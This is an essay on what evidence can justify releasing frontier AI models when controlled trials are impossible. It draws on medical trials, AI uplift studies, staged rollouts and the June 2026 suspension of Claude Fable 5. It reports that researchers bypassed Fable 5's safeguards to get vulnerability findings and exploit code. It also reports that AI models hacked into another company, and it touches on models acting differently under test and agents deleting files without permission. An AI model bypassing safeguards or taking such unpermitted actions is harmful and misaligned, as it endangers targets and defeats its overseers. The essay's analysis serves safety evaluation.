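# What evidence can justify releasing a frontier AI system when controlled field trials are not possible

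## What evidence hierarchies are and how frontier AI is released now

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability, together with the tools and safeguards its developer releases with it. Releasing it means making it available to users, in full or in stages, and someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to allow that. Drug regulators make similar decisions many times a year, and since the 1960s they have preferred evidence from randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign people or groups by chance to receive an intervention or not, then compare what happens to them. Nobody can run such a trial for some of the harms people most fear from AI. For example, measuring how much a new hacking tool increases attacks on hospitals would require giving it to a random selection of criminals, which no regulator will do.

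Suppose a developer wants to release a new model next month, and the regulator worries that a small group with modest skills could use it to shut down a water utility. The developer's file contains benchmark scores, which are results on fixed sets of test problems. The new model scored well above its predecessor at finding software flaws. The file also contains reports from red teams, people the developer asked to break the model's safeguards, who found a few partial bypasses in several hundred hours of work. Finally, it contains a year of records on the previous model, in which nobody traced an attack on a utility to that model's use.

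The benchmark results, the red-team findings and the previous model's record are all evidence, but none of them comes from a trial of the harm that worries the regulator. The benchmark doesn't include attackers. The red teams stopped when their contract ended, but real attackers can keep trying. The previous model was weaker, which may be the only reason no harm occurred. How well this evidence can substitute for a trial depends on what a trial would have added.

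### What a trial protects against

A trial that Britain's Medical Research Council published in 1948 shows the parts in practice. Doctors gave 55 patients with tuberculosis of the lungs bed rest and a new drug, streptomycin, and gave 52 others bed rest alone. Six months later, 4 of the 55 patients given streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 given only bed rest.

Random numbers in sealed envelopes determined who got the drug. If the doctors had chosen, they might have picked hardier patients and mistaken the effect of that hardiness for the effect of the drug. Statisticians call this confounding, which occurs when a difference between the compared groups affects the outcome and is mistaken for the effect under study. Without randomising, researchers can match groups on characteristics they have measured, such as age or severity of illness. Randomising also balances unmeasured characteristics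 on average, and researchers can estimate how much imbalance is likely to remain by chance.

The 52 patients on bed rest were a concurrent control, a comparison group that researchers follow over the same period as the treated group. Of the 55 patients given streptomycin, 51 were alive, but so were 38 of the 52 controls. Without that comparison, a doctor might have credited the drug with every survival, even though patients also recover on their own, nursing improves, and a bad winter ends. Separating the effect of a release from other changes is an acute problem for the AI reviewer, because between releases attackers learn, defenders repair their software and rival developers release their own models. A rise in attacks after a release might come from any of these.

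Blinding means keeping people from knowing who received what. It guards against the effects of expectation. Patients who know they are on the new drug may report feeling better, and doctors may look after them more closely. The streptomycin patients knew they were being treated because they got four injections a day, but the specialists who read the chest X-rays did not know which group each film came from. Blinding matters a great deal when someone has to judge the outcome, as is usually the case in AI testing, and little when the outcome is death. For example, an expert who grades how dangerous an attack plan is should not know whether its writer had the model's help.

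None of this makes up for a trial that is too small, or that measures the wrong outcome in the wrong people. The Medical Research Council's trial had 107 patients, too few to detect a side effect that affects one person in ten thousand. A field trial is a controlled trial run in the real setting of use and planned before the outcomes are known. It addresses the problem of setting but does not make rare effects easier to detect.

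### From fixed ranks to GRADE

An evidence hierarchy ranks kinds of study by how well they guard against wrong conclusions. The Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination drew up an influential early one in 1979 to decide which check-ups were worth doing. It put evidence from at least one proper randomised trial at the top, studies that compare groups without randomising them in the middle, and the opinions of respected authorities at the bottom. Later versions added levels, and most now look roughly like this, from weakest to strongest.

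| Kind of study | What researchers compare | How it most often misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Case report or case series | Nothing: they describe one patient or several | Nobody knows what would have happened anyway |
| Case-control study | The past exposures of people with and without the outcome | Faulty memory, or a badly chosen comparison group |
| Cohort study | People who did and did not get the treatment, followed over time | Confounding |
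| Randomised controlled trial | Groups formed by chance | Too few people, too short a time, or unrepresentative patients |
| Systematic review of trials | All the trials that a planned search turns up | Poor trials, or trials that nobody published |

Fixed ranks can mislead because a study's design is only part of its quality. A strict hierarchy places a sloppy trial that lost a third of its patients to follow-up above a careful cohort study of a million people. The Canadians recognized that uncontrolled experience could be convincing when effects were as dramatic as penicillin's in the 1940s, and they placed such results in the middle of their scale. Guideline bodies also used inconsistent scales. Three of them recommended anticoagulants for the same group of heart patients but gave the advice three different grades.

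In 2000 a group of guideline writers and methodologists set out to replace these schemes with a common one, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). A GRADE panel starts with an outcome, such as death within a year, and gathers all the relevant studies. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty and evidence from observational studies starts at low. The panel then lowers the rating for defects such as bias or a poor match to the question, or raises it for reasons such as a very large effect. The final rating is high, moderate, low or very low, and reflects how confident the panel is that the true effect lies close to the estimate.

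GRADE panels also rate the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of their recommendation, which depends on benefits, harms, costs and what patients value. They can strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if the patient will probably die without it. This separation is perhaps the most useful part of GRADE for AI. A reviewer can acknowledge that the evidence about an attack on a utility is of very low certainty and still have to decide whether to approve release, and the rating alone does not determine that decision.

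The rest of the medical approach to rating evidence applies less well to AI. It is designed to assess whether a treatment changes an outcome in people, but much of a developer's evidence is about the system by itself. A benchmark score, for example, has no place in the medical hierarchy. Before anyone can rate such evidence, they have to know which claim it supports.

### Four claims behind one release

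"This model is safe to release" usually packs together several claims that can be true or false separately.

One concerns capability, meaning whether the system can do something dangerous at all. A single genuine success proves that the model can find and exploit a serious flaw, but even a hundred failures don't prove that it can't, because the testers may have asked badly. Good capability tests therefore remove the safeguards. Developers frequently do this for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main AI testing unit, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

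Propensity, unlike capability, concerns how often a model does something. A model that can break into a computer may never do so unless a user asks, or it may do so unasked while pursuing some other task. Measuring propensity requires many observations in realistic conditions, and a model that does not behave better because it has recognised a test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic then confirmed three incidents of its own, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Such incidents establish that the behaviour happens, but its rate is unknown because nobody has counted the occasions on which it could have happened and did not.

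Safeguards have to hold against people who are trying to defeat them, so an average block rate is of little use. If a filter blocks 99 requests in 100, an attacker will look for the one that gets through and share it with others. The important facts are how skilled the testers were, how long they had, and how much a successful jailbreak (a technique for bypassing the safeguards) let them do.

Claims about a model's benefits also need evidence, but developers are rarely asked for it as seriously as they are for evidence about risks. Randomised trials are a good way to test whether programmers finish more work with the model or patients get better advice, and they usually do little harm. Benchmark scores can't replace these trials because the claims are about people using the system.

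The claims depend on one another. Misuse requires a dangerous capability and safeguards that fail, while harm from the model's own conduct requires a capability and a propensity to use it harmfully. Good evidence that a capability is absent therefore makes much of the remaining testing unnecessary, which makes it easier to show that a weak model is safe to release. Once a model is clearly capable, the case for release depends mainly on evidence about its safeguards and propensities, where a clean result, meaning a test in which no harmful behaviour was observed, is hardest to interpret. A common mistake is to respond to doubt about one claim with evidence for another.

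### Who decides on a release in December 2026

In the United States, the developer normally decides whether to release a frontier model. The large developers publish frameworks for making this decision, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Broadly, the company describes capabilities that would be dangerous, tests for them, and sets out the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. California and the European Union add legal duties, but the company that wants to release the model still sets most of the thresholds, runs most of the tests and interprets the results.

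Government testers often get access to a model before the public does. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate their models before and after release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, which it has since renegotiated, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of models that were still unreleased. The announcement describes no passing mark and no power to stop a release. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

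President Trump added a second channel on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before their planned release to "other trusted partners", companies that get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Press reports commonly describe the 30 days as running up to release, which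 suggests public release, but the order counts them back from the planned release to these partners, which comes earlier.

The section ends by stating that it must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. Developers can therefore choose whether to take part, but the order gives them no such choice about the benchmarking itself, and Breaking Defense (2026) concluded that they cannot opt out of NSA oversight. Of the four claims, the threshold covers only capability, and only in hacking. A model that greatly helped someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not cross it. The Congressional Research Service listed other gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

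A White House official said in early August that the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The public has not seen it, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites sources who said only participating companies would get the details. The framework reportedly applies to proprietary models, and the White House reportedly accepted the companies' request to keep running A/B tests during development without interference, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An A/B test shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares the results. It is a randomised controlled trial, and probably the only kind that AI developers run routinely.

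A cyber benchmark can reasonably be kept secret, because developers could train their models on published questions and criminals could use published scores to choose which model to buy. That does not justify keeping the whole procedure secret, and the order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal offices under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the rules (*Complaint*, 2026). The government handed over 132 pages in September, which revealed very little, as Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. It later declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

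In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu raises the scientific objection that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. The centres Liu names already have Department of Defense contracts, secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not rely on funding from the developers whose models they would assess. They could check the benchmark without making it public, but developers and others would still not know what evidence is enough.

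### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

That omission had already had consequences in June, before the framework existed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that Fable 5 scored 53.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, compared with 45.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

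In a letter on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government's intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

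Anthropic wrote that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company gave a fuller account at the end of the month in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

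Before release, Anthropic reported that its own teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Three days after release, the US government acted on a finding from outside this testing. No public document stated what sort of finding should prompt such action.

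The government and Anthropic seem to have been arguing about different claims, though the government's position has to be reconstructed. Amazon's report was evidence that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed. Anthropic replied that other models already offered the capabilities this bypass exposed. Both claims can be correct, and which one matters depends on the rule for suspending a model. A rule that suspends any model whose safeguards are bypassed would cover Fable 5 and, by Anthropic's reckoning, every other frontier model, since none resists all narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic's comparison was a good answer, at least for this bypass, if the rule is to suspend a model only when a bypass gives attackers something they could not otherwise get. Even then, the answer was incomplete, because a bypass found within three days may be a sign of others, and Anthropic itself described the underlying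 model as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The government may also have had evidence that it could not disclose. Outsiders cannot tell, because nearly everything public about the technical dispute comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in defending its product.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the restriction, telling Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export the models, in a letter quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News,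 2026). Users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

By then some observers no longer believed the arrangement was "voluntary". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the executive order had set up a licensing regime in all but name. It cited Fable 5 and reports that OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. The suspension rested on export-control law, not on the order, but the distinction may matter little to a developer planning a release. The older debate over whether America needs an "FDA for AI" therefore seems somewhat removed from how releases now work.

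Anthropic conceded in its June account that governments "have no agreed-upon standard for when to act". It began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores each technique on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could come across it. As first published, the scale doesn't set a score at which a government should suspend a model.

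## Deciding which claims can still be tested in a controlled trial

People who call a trial of an AI system infeasible usually have one particular trial in mind, and it tends to be the worst one available, such as giving a hacking tool to randomly chosen criminals. That trial would combine several questions, such as whether the model helps an unskilled attacker and whether hospitals' defences hold, and researchers can test some of them separately. Different obstacles rule out different trials, so the reviewer needs to know exactly what prevents the proposed one.

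### What makes a trial impossible

Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to release a pathogen or attack a working water plant. US drug regulators face the same obstacle with treatments for nerve agents and anthrax, and the Animal Rule lets them accept evidence of benefit from animals. AI researchers can still run a randomised trial of the steps that come before the harm, by giving half the volunteers the model and comparing how many in each group manage to grow a harmless virus or break into a replica of the plant's controls. Such a trial doesn't test whether attackers would intend harm or whether they could turn these skills into real damage.

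Other harms are too rare to measure in a trial. If one user in ten million would attempt an attack, no trial of affordable size is likely to include such a user. A randomised trial can still measure more common events that might lead to a rare harm, such as a user getting past a safeguard or an AI agent taking an action its user had forbidden. But it would not show whether those events predict the harm.

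A control group is no longer a fair comparison when effects spread from users to non-users, such as when fraudsters use a model against people who have never used it. Researchers can often contain the spread by randomising schools, companies or towns instead of individuals. This does not work for effects that cross every boundary, such as a new way of attacking software used worldwide.

The system may also change before the results arrive. If a trial takes a year to run and publish, few people will still use the model it tested. Researchers can reduce this problem by running shorter trials, or by maintaining a standing trial with a fixed task and participant pool and testing each new model in it as it appears.

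Finally, some releases cannot be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy, so no monitoring board can stop a trial. Any randomised trial has to happen earlier, while the developer still hosts the model and can switch it off.

This list does not include cost or delay. They may be good reasons not to run a trial, but a developer who cites them is making a judgement about priorities, and the reviewer is entitled to disagree.

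### Trials during the Ebola epidemic

Doctors had a version of this argument during the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, which killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. In October 2014 a group of physicians and ethicists argued in *The Lancet* that it was wrong to randomise patients to ordinary care when most who received it died. US Food and Drug Administration officials replied in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that nobody knew whether the experimental drugs helped or harmed patients, and that finding out required a concurrent control group.

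The officials turned out to have the stronger argument, though not in time to help many patients. One randomised trial, of the antibody mixture ZMapp, enrolled only 72 people before the epidemic waned. Eight of the 36 patients given ZMapp died, compared with 13 of the 35 in the other group whose outcomes were counted. This result was encouraging but far from conclusive. In the next large outbreak, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, researchers gave every patient an experimental treatment chosen at random. About half of those given ZMapp died, compared with about a third of those given either of two newer antibody treatments. If doctors had simply given everyone ZMapp, the most promising drug of 2014, they might have kept using an inferior treatment.

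The vaccine researchers in Guinea dealt with the objection differently, by offering the vaccine to both groups and randomising when they got it. A conventional control group would have received a placebo or a vaccine against another disease. According to *The ring vaccination trial*, which set out the design, this was unacceptable in Guinea because it would leave vulnerable people unprotected when a potentially effective vaccine was available.

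*Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease* (Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues, 2017) describes how this worked. When a laboratory confirmed a case, a team listed the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts, who together formed a "ring". Nobody learned whether the ring would get the vaccine immediately or 21 days later until the team had closed the list, so staff could not steer particular people into the early group. The laboratories that confirmed new cases did not know which group each ring was in. The researchers counted only illness that began at least ten days after randomisation, since people who fell ill sooner had probably caught the virus before a vaccine could protect them.

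The trial randomised 98 rings, 51 to immediate vaccination and 47 to delayed vaccination. None of the 2,119 people vaccinated immediately became a case after day ten. Everyone eligible in the delayed rings was counted, and 16 of them became cases, in seven rings. The estimated efficacy was 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68.9% to 100%.

The ring design mattered as much as the delay. Only about 0.13% of people in the three worst-hit countries caught Ebola, so an ordinary trial would have enrolled mostly people who were never exposed to the virus. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* says the ring design took the trial to where transmission was occurring. The meeting report *Alternative approaches to phase III clinical trials for vaccine efficacy and licensure* says earlier vaccine trials in Liberia and Sierra Leone had produced no informative efficacy data, partly because cases were declining.

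The 100% result is less certain than it looks. An independent board recommended ending randomisation in July 2015 although the interim result had missed the statistical threshold set in advance. The main comparison is also between people who accepted the vaccine and everyone eligible in the delayed rings, including people who had refused it, and these two groups may differ in their exposure. The meeting report counts only ten cases in four delayed rings, apparently because it leaves out people who had not consented at the first visit. Even with that smaller count, the difference between zero cases and ten is hard to explain unless the vaccine works.

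Randomising the order of access and looking where events are concentrated are both features of this design that carry over to AI. The ethics carry over less well, because the people in Guinea's early rings stood to gain from the vaccine and had agreed to take it. When a developer gives a risky system to an early group, much of the risk falls on outsiders who have not agreed to it.

### Uplift studies

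An uplift study is a trial that measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance at a task. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about and randomise who gets the system. To avoid the ethical obstacle to testing real harm, they set a harmless task that requires the same skills as an attack. Someone who doesn't know who had access then scores the results.

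Each of those choices can change the answer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025) says that uplift "is not well defined" and argues that researchers should choose the outcome they measure based on an explicit account of the threat. It also argues that they should describe how people use the system instead of testing whether uplift occurred, since no regulator currently needs a yes-or-no answer. A reviewer who must decide by a release date does need that answer, or something close to it. But the paper's case for observing people as they work is strong, and the results of the largest laboratory trial supported it.

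Most early studies were small. Those listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) include two laboratory studies, with eight and ten participants, and a 2024 OpenAI trial in which 50 experts and 50 students used either GPT-4 and the web or the web alone. GPT-4 gave at most mild uplift in that trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect in work done entirely at a computer, where novices with large language models (LLMs) were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models working alone often did better than the novices they were helping, so a more skilful user could probably get more out of them than this figure suggests.

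None of this showed whether novices could do the laboratory work by hand. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the laboratory trial's researchers for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A benchmark like that can't show whether a beginner will make practical mistakes such as contaminating the cells.

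### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people from the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The 77 people in the LLM group could use the internet and any frontier model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The 76 in the internet group could use the internet, but firewalls blocked chatbots and AI search summaries. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial provides little evidence about whether safeguards work. All participants had four hours of training in using LLMs before learning which group they were in.

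The participants worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Together, the tasks resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to pipette accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble two loops of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure an amount of RNA. They received no protocol, and the list of materials included unnecessary items. Two couriers collected the samples, and the assessors received them mixed together, without knowing whose they were.

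The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly (molecular cloning) and virus production. Four of the 77 people in the LLM group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). In the table, a risk ratio above 1 means the LLM group succeeded more often.

| Outcome | Difference in success rate, percentage points (95% interval) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
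|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Every interval for the risk ratio includes 1, so this is a null result, but it does not show that LLMs had no effect. The interval for the main outcome runs from a cut in success of about three quarters to an increase of more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them, but the work proved much harder than expected. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds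 of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The other measurements suggest that the LLM helped somewhat. The LLM group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 stages, and for 21 of these, more people in the LLM group than in the other group reached the stage. Using a statistical model chosen after the fact to pool the tasks, they estimated a 1.42-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Among people who attended nearly every session, the LLM group's advantage in cell culture was statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). That comparison deserves less weight because attendance came after randomisation, so the regular attenders in the two groups may have differed in other ways. The trial is fair evidence against a very large effect on single tasks, but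 it provides almost no information about the full sequence.

The result is even weaker evidence about later models. Participants began with systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. They got access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warned against using the result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

A null result might carry over to stronger models if participants failed for lack of manual skill, since better text would not fix that. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked whether this was the obstacle by reading the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In the cloning task, participants had to pick the right DNA fragments from a set of 17 before assembling them. Sixty members of the LLM group requested materials. The original analysis credited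 56 of them with requesting the right fragments, but only 12 succeeded, which looked like a failure of manual skill. However, many of the 56 had requested wrong fragments along with the right ones. Of the 60, 27 used a wrong combination in their final attempt, including the four whose requests the original analysis had marked as wrong, and another four used a wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

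Bad advice from the models seems to have stopped many participants before a lack of manual skill could. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. We should therefore expect more uplift from newer models, but only another trial could measure it. A reviewer in December 2026 should give the 2025 result very little weight as evidence in favour of a new release.

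Even a precise estimate of uplift would not measure harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That judgment may be sensible, but the trial did not test it.

### Keeping the groups different

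The Boston researchers could keep chatbots out of a laboratory, but researchers running most trials of AI cannot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 guidelines and lists many ways such trials go wrong, three of which matter especially here.

Contamination occurs when people in the control group get the treatment, for example by opening a chatbot on their own phones. The guidelines recommend logging what each person actually used. Researchers should then compare people by the group they were assigned to, regardless of what they did, and use an estimate of the effect on those who complied only as a check. In the Boston trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted that they occasionally used AI, and excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

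Spillover occurs when one person's treatment affects someone else's outcome, as when an employee with the model passes AI-written templates to colleagues without it. Researchers can address this by randomising whole teams, but they then need many teams, because fifty people in two teams provide much less information than fifty people working separately.

The provider may also update the system during a study, sometimes without notice. The guidelines recommend fixing the version. Hong and colleagues deliberately allowed new models into their study, which is closer to what a real novice would have, but their result cannot be attributed to any one model.

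Contamination usually makes the groups look more alike, and so does spillover when the control group benefits from it. This error is cautious when the claim is about benefits, but when the claim is about danger, it makes a harmful model look harmless. The guidelines' advice to require a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects raises the same problem. A strict threshold protects against reporting an effect that doesn't exist, which is sensible for a study of productivity. A safety reviewer has more to fear from missing a real effect, and should probably look first at the upper end of the confidence interval. The guidelines' text also acknowledges that they are untested and describes them as a starting point for standards.

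A trial may even lose its control group if people refuse to work without AI. METR (2026) tried to repeat a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers had taken 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. The new trial had 57 programmers and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of more than 800 tasks. Returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% interval: 38% less to 9% more), and newcomers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considered these estimates unreliable. Some programmers declined to take part because they would not work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the true speed-up was probably larger. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from taking part.

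One option is a trial in which every participant works with AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, randomised participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single task, so the figure is weak evidence. The design is more useful to a reviewer, because a release adds a new model when the older one is already available. It would also have been directly relevant to the dispute over Fable 5 in June, when Anthropic argued that weaker models could already do what the bypass had exposed.

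### Randomising the release itself

Uplift studies take place before release, with recruits and artificial tasks. A developer can also randomise the release itself, as the Guinea researchers randomised the vaccine's timing. Developers often give access in stages anyway. In a randomised staged rollout, they choose at random which customers get access first, and researchers compare the early and late groups until the late group gets access. A developer can also use a temporary holdback group, giving nearly everyone the new model while keeping a small random share of customers on the old one for a few weeks.

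Both are field trials if the developer specifies the outcomes in advance, and both take little extra work, since developers already run A/B tests. They suit fairly common outcomes that appear in the developer's records or in a survey of users. For example, a developer could compare how often agents delete files without permission, how often accounts trigger fraud alarms, or how often users report that the model gave them dangerous medical advice. It should randomise whole companies when colleagues share work, and it should keep both model versions unchanged during the comparison.

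A staged rollout won't reveal much about attackers, because an attacker assigned to the late group can open another account or buy access from someone in the early group, and nobody's records include the victims. Stages also provide no protection unless someone reviews the early results before the next stage begins and has the power to stop it. As with the vaccine, making people wait is justified only until the answer is known, so if the new model turns out to be clearly safer, keeping a holdback group on the old one becomes hard to defend.

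The 2026 guidelines call for informed consent and suggest offering the control group access afterwards, which a staged rollout does automatically. A trial can get consent from users but not from the people they might harm, so a randomised rollout is appropriate only once other evidence shows that serious harm to outsiders is unlikely.

### Sorting the claims behind one release

In the earlier example, a developer has a model to release next month and a regulator is worried about a water utility. The regulator's fear and the developer's case can be divided into at least six claims.

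| Claim | Where it goes | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot break into a utility's control system by itself | Direct test, no control group needed | Repeated attempts on a replica, with the safeguards off |
| It gives people with modest skills little more help than the previous model does | Trial before release | Volunteers randomised to the new or the old model, attacking the replica |
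| Its safeguards hold against determined attackers | Part trial, part substitute | Testers randomised to old or new safeguards, then open-ended attack by others |
| Its agents rarely take forbidden actions in ordinary use | Trial during release for common lapses, substitute for rare disasters | A staged rollout, with the old model as control |
| It helps utilities to defend themselves | Trial before public release | Utilities randomised to earlier or later access, counting the flaws they repair |
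| Its release will not lead to more successful attacks on utilities | Substitute | No trial: attacks are rare, spread beyond users and cannot be undone |

The developer should fund a trial of the second claim first, because that claim is closest to the regulator's worry and can be tested in the time available. The developer could recruit 80 people with some training in computing but none in industrial systems, and give each of them two days with one of the models. The trial should measure how far each person gets, from finding a way into the network to changing a pump's settings. If it counted only complete shutdowns, nearly everyone might fail, and the result would be as hard to interpret as the Boston one. The safeguards should be off, so that the trial measures what an attacker would gain from a successful jailbreak. The regulator and the developer should also agree beforehand how large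 a difference would be worrying, and whether 80 people are enough to detect it.

The trial of safeguards can show that the new safeguards take longer to break than the old ones, but it can't show that nobody will break them. The trial with utilities is easy to overlook because it measures a benefit, but it may matter a good deal to the decision. If 40 utilities are to get early access and the developer can only support 20 at a time, choosing the first 20 by lot is fair, and the 20 still waiting serve as a control group. Utilities that share a software supplier should go into the same group, because otherwise repairs made in one group will also reach the other.

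The last remaining claim is the one the regulator cares about. No trial can replace the developer's records on the previous model, so the regulator has to decide how much weight to give a comparison with that model.

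## Comparing a new system with earlier ones

The developer's year of records on its previous model is a historical control, a comparison group taken from earlier records rather than run alongside the new treatment or system. Nobody traced an attack on a utility to the old model, and the developer wants the regulator to expect the same of the new one. Before release, the records can only support a forecast, because the public hasn't used the new model. Once it has users, the developer can count incidents under both models and may claim that the new one is no riskier.

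Doctors have long been tempted to make the same kind of comparison, between patients on a new treatment and earlier patients. Peto, Pike and colleagues (1976), in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, warn that this has one "overwhelming disadvantage", because the earlier patients may differ from the new ones in ways that have nothing to do with the treatment. They also describe why the method attracts cancer researchers. If every patient gets the new treatment, nobody has to explain randomisation to them, and the treated group is larger. The control group comes from old files, so it can be larger still. Such a study is also quicker and cheaper, and it spares patients a treatment that their doctors expect to be worse.

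### Pocock's conditions

In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed six conditions for an acceptable historical control. The table paraphrases them from *Summarising salient information on historical controls* (Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues, 2020) and adds a rough equivalent of each for comparing two AI models.

| Pocock's condition | Equivalent for two models |
|---|---|
| The old group had a precisely defined standard treatment, identical to that of the new trial's controls | The records cover one fixed version of the old model, with one set of safeguards |
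| The group comes from a recent study with the same entry requirements | The records are recent, and the same kinds of customer had access |
| Researchers evaluated the treatment in the same way | The developer used the same monitors and the same definition of an incident |
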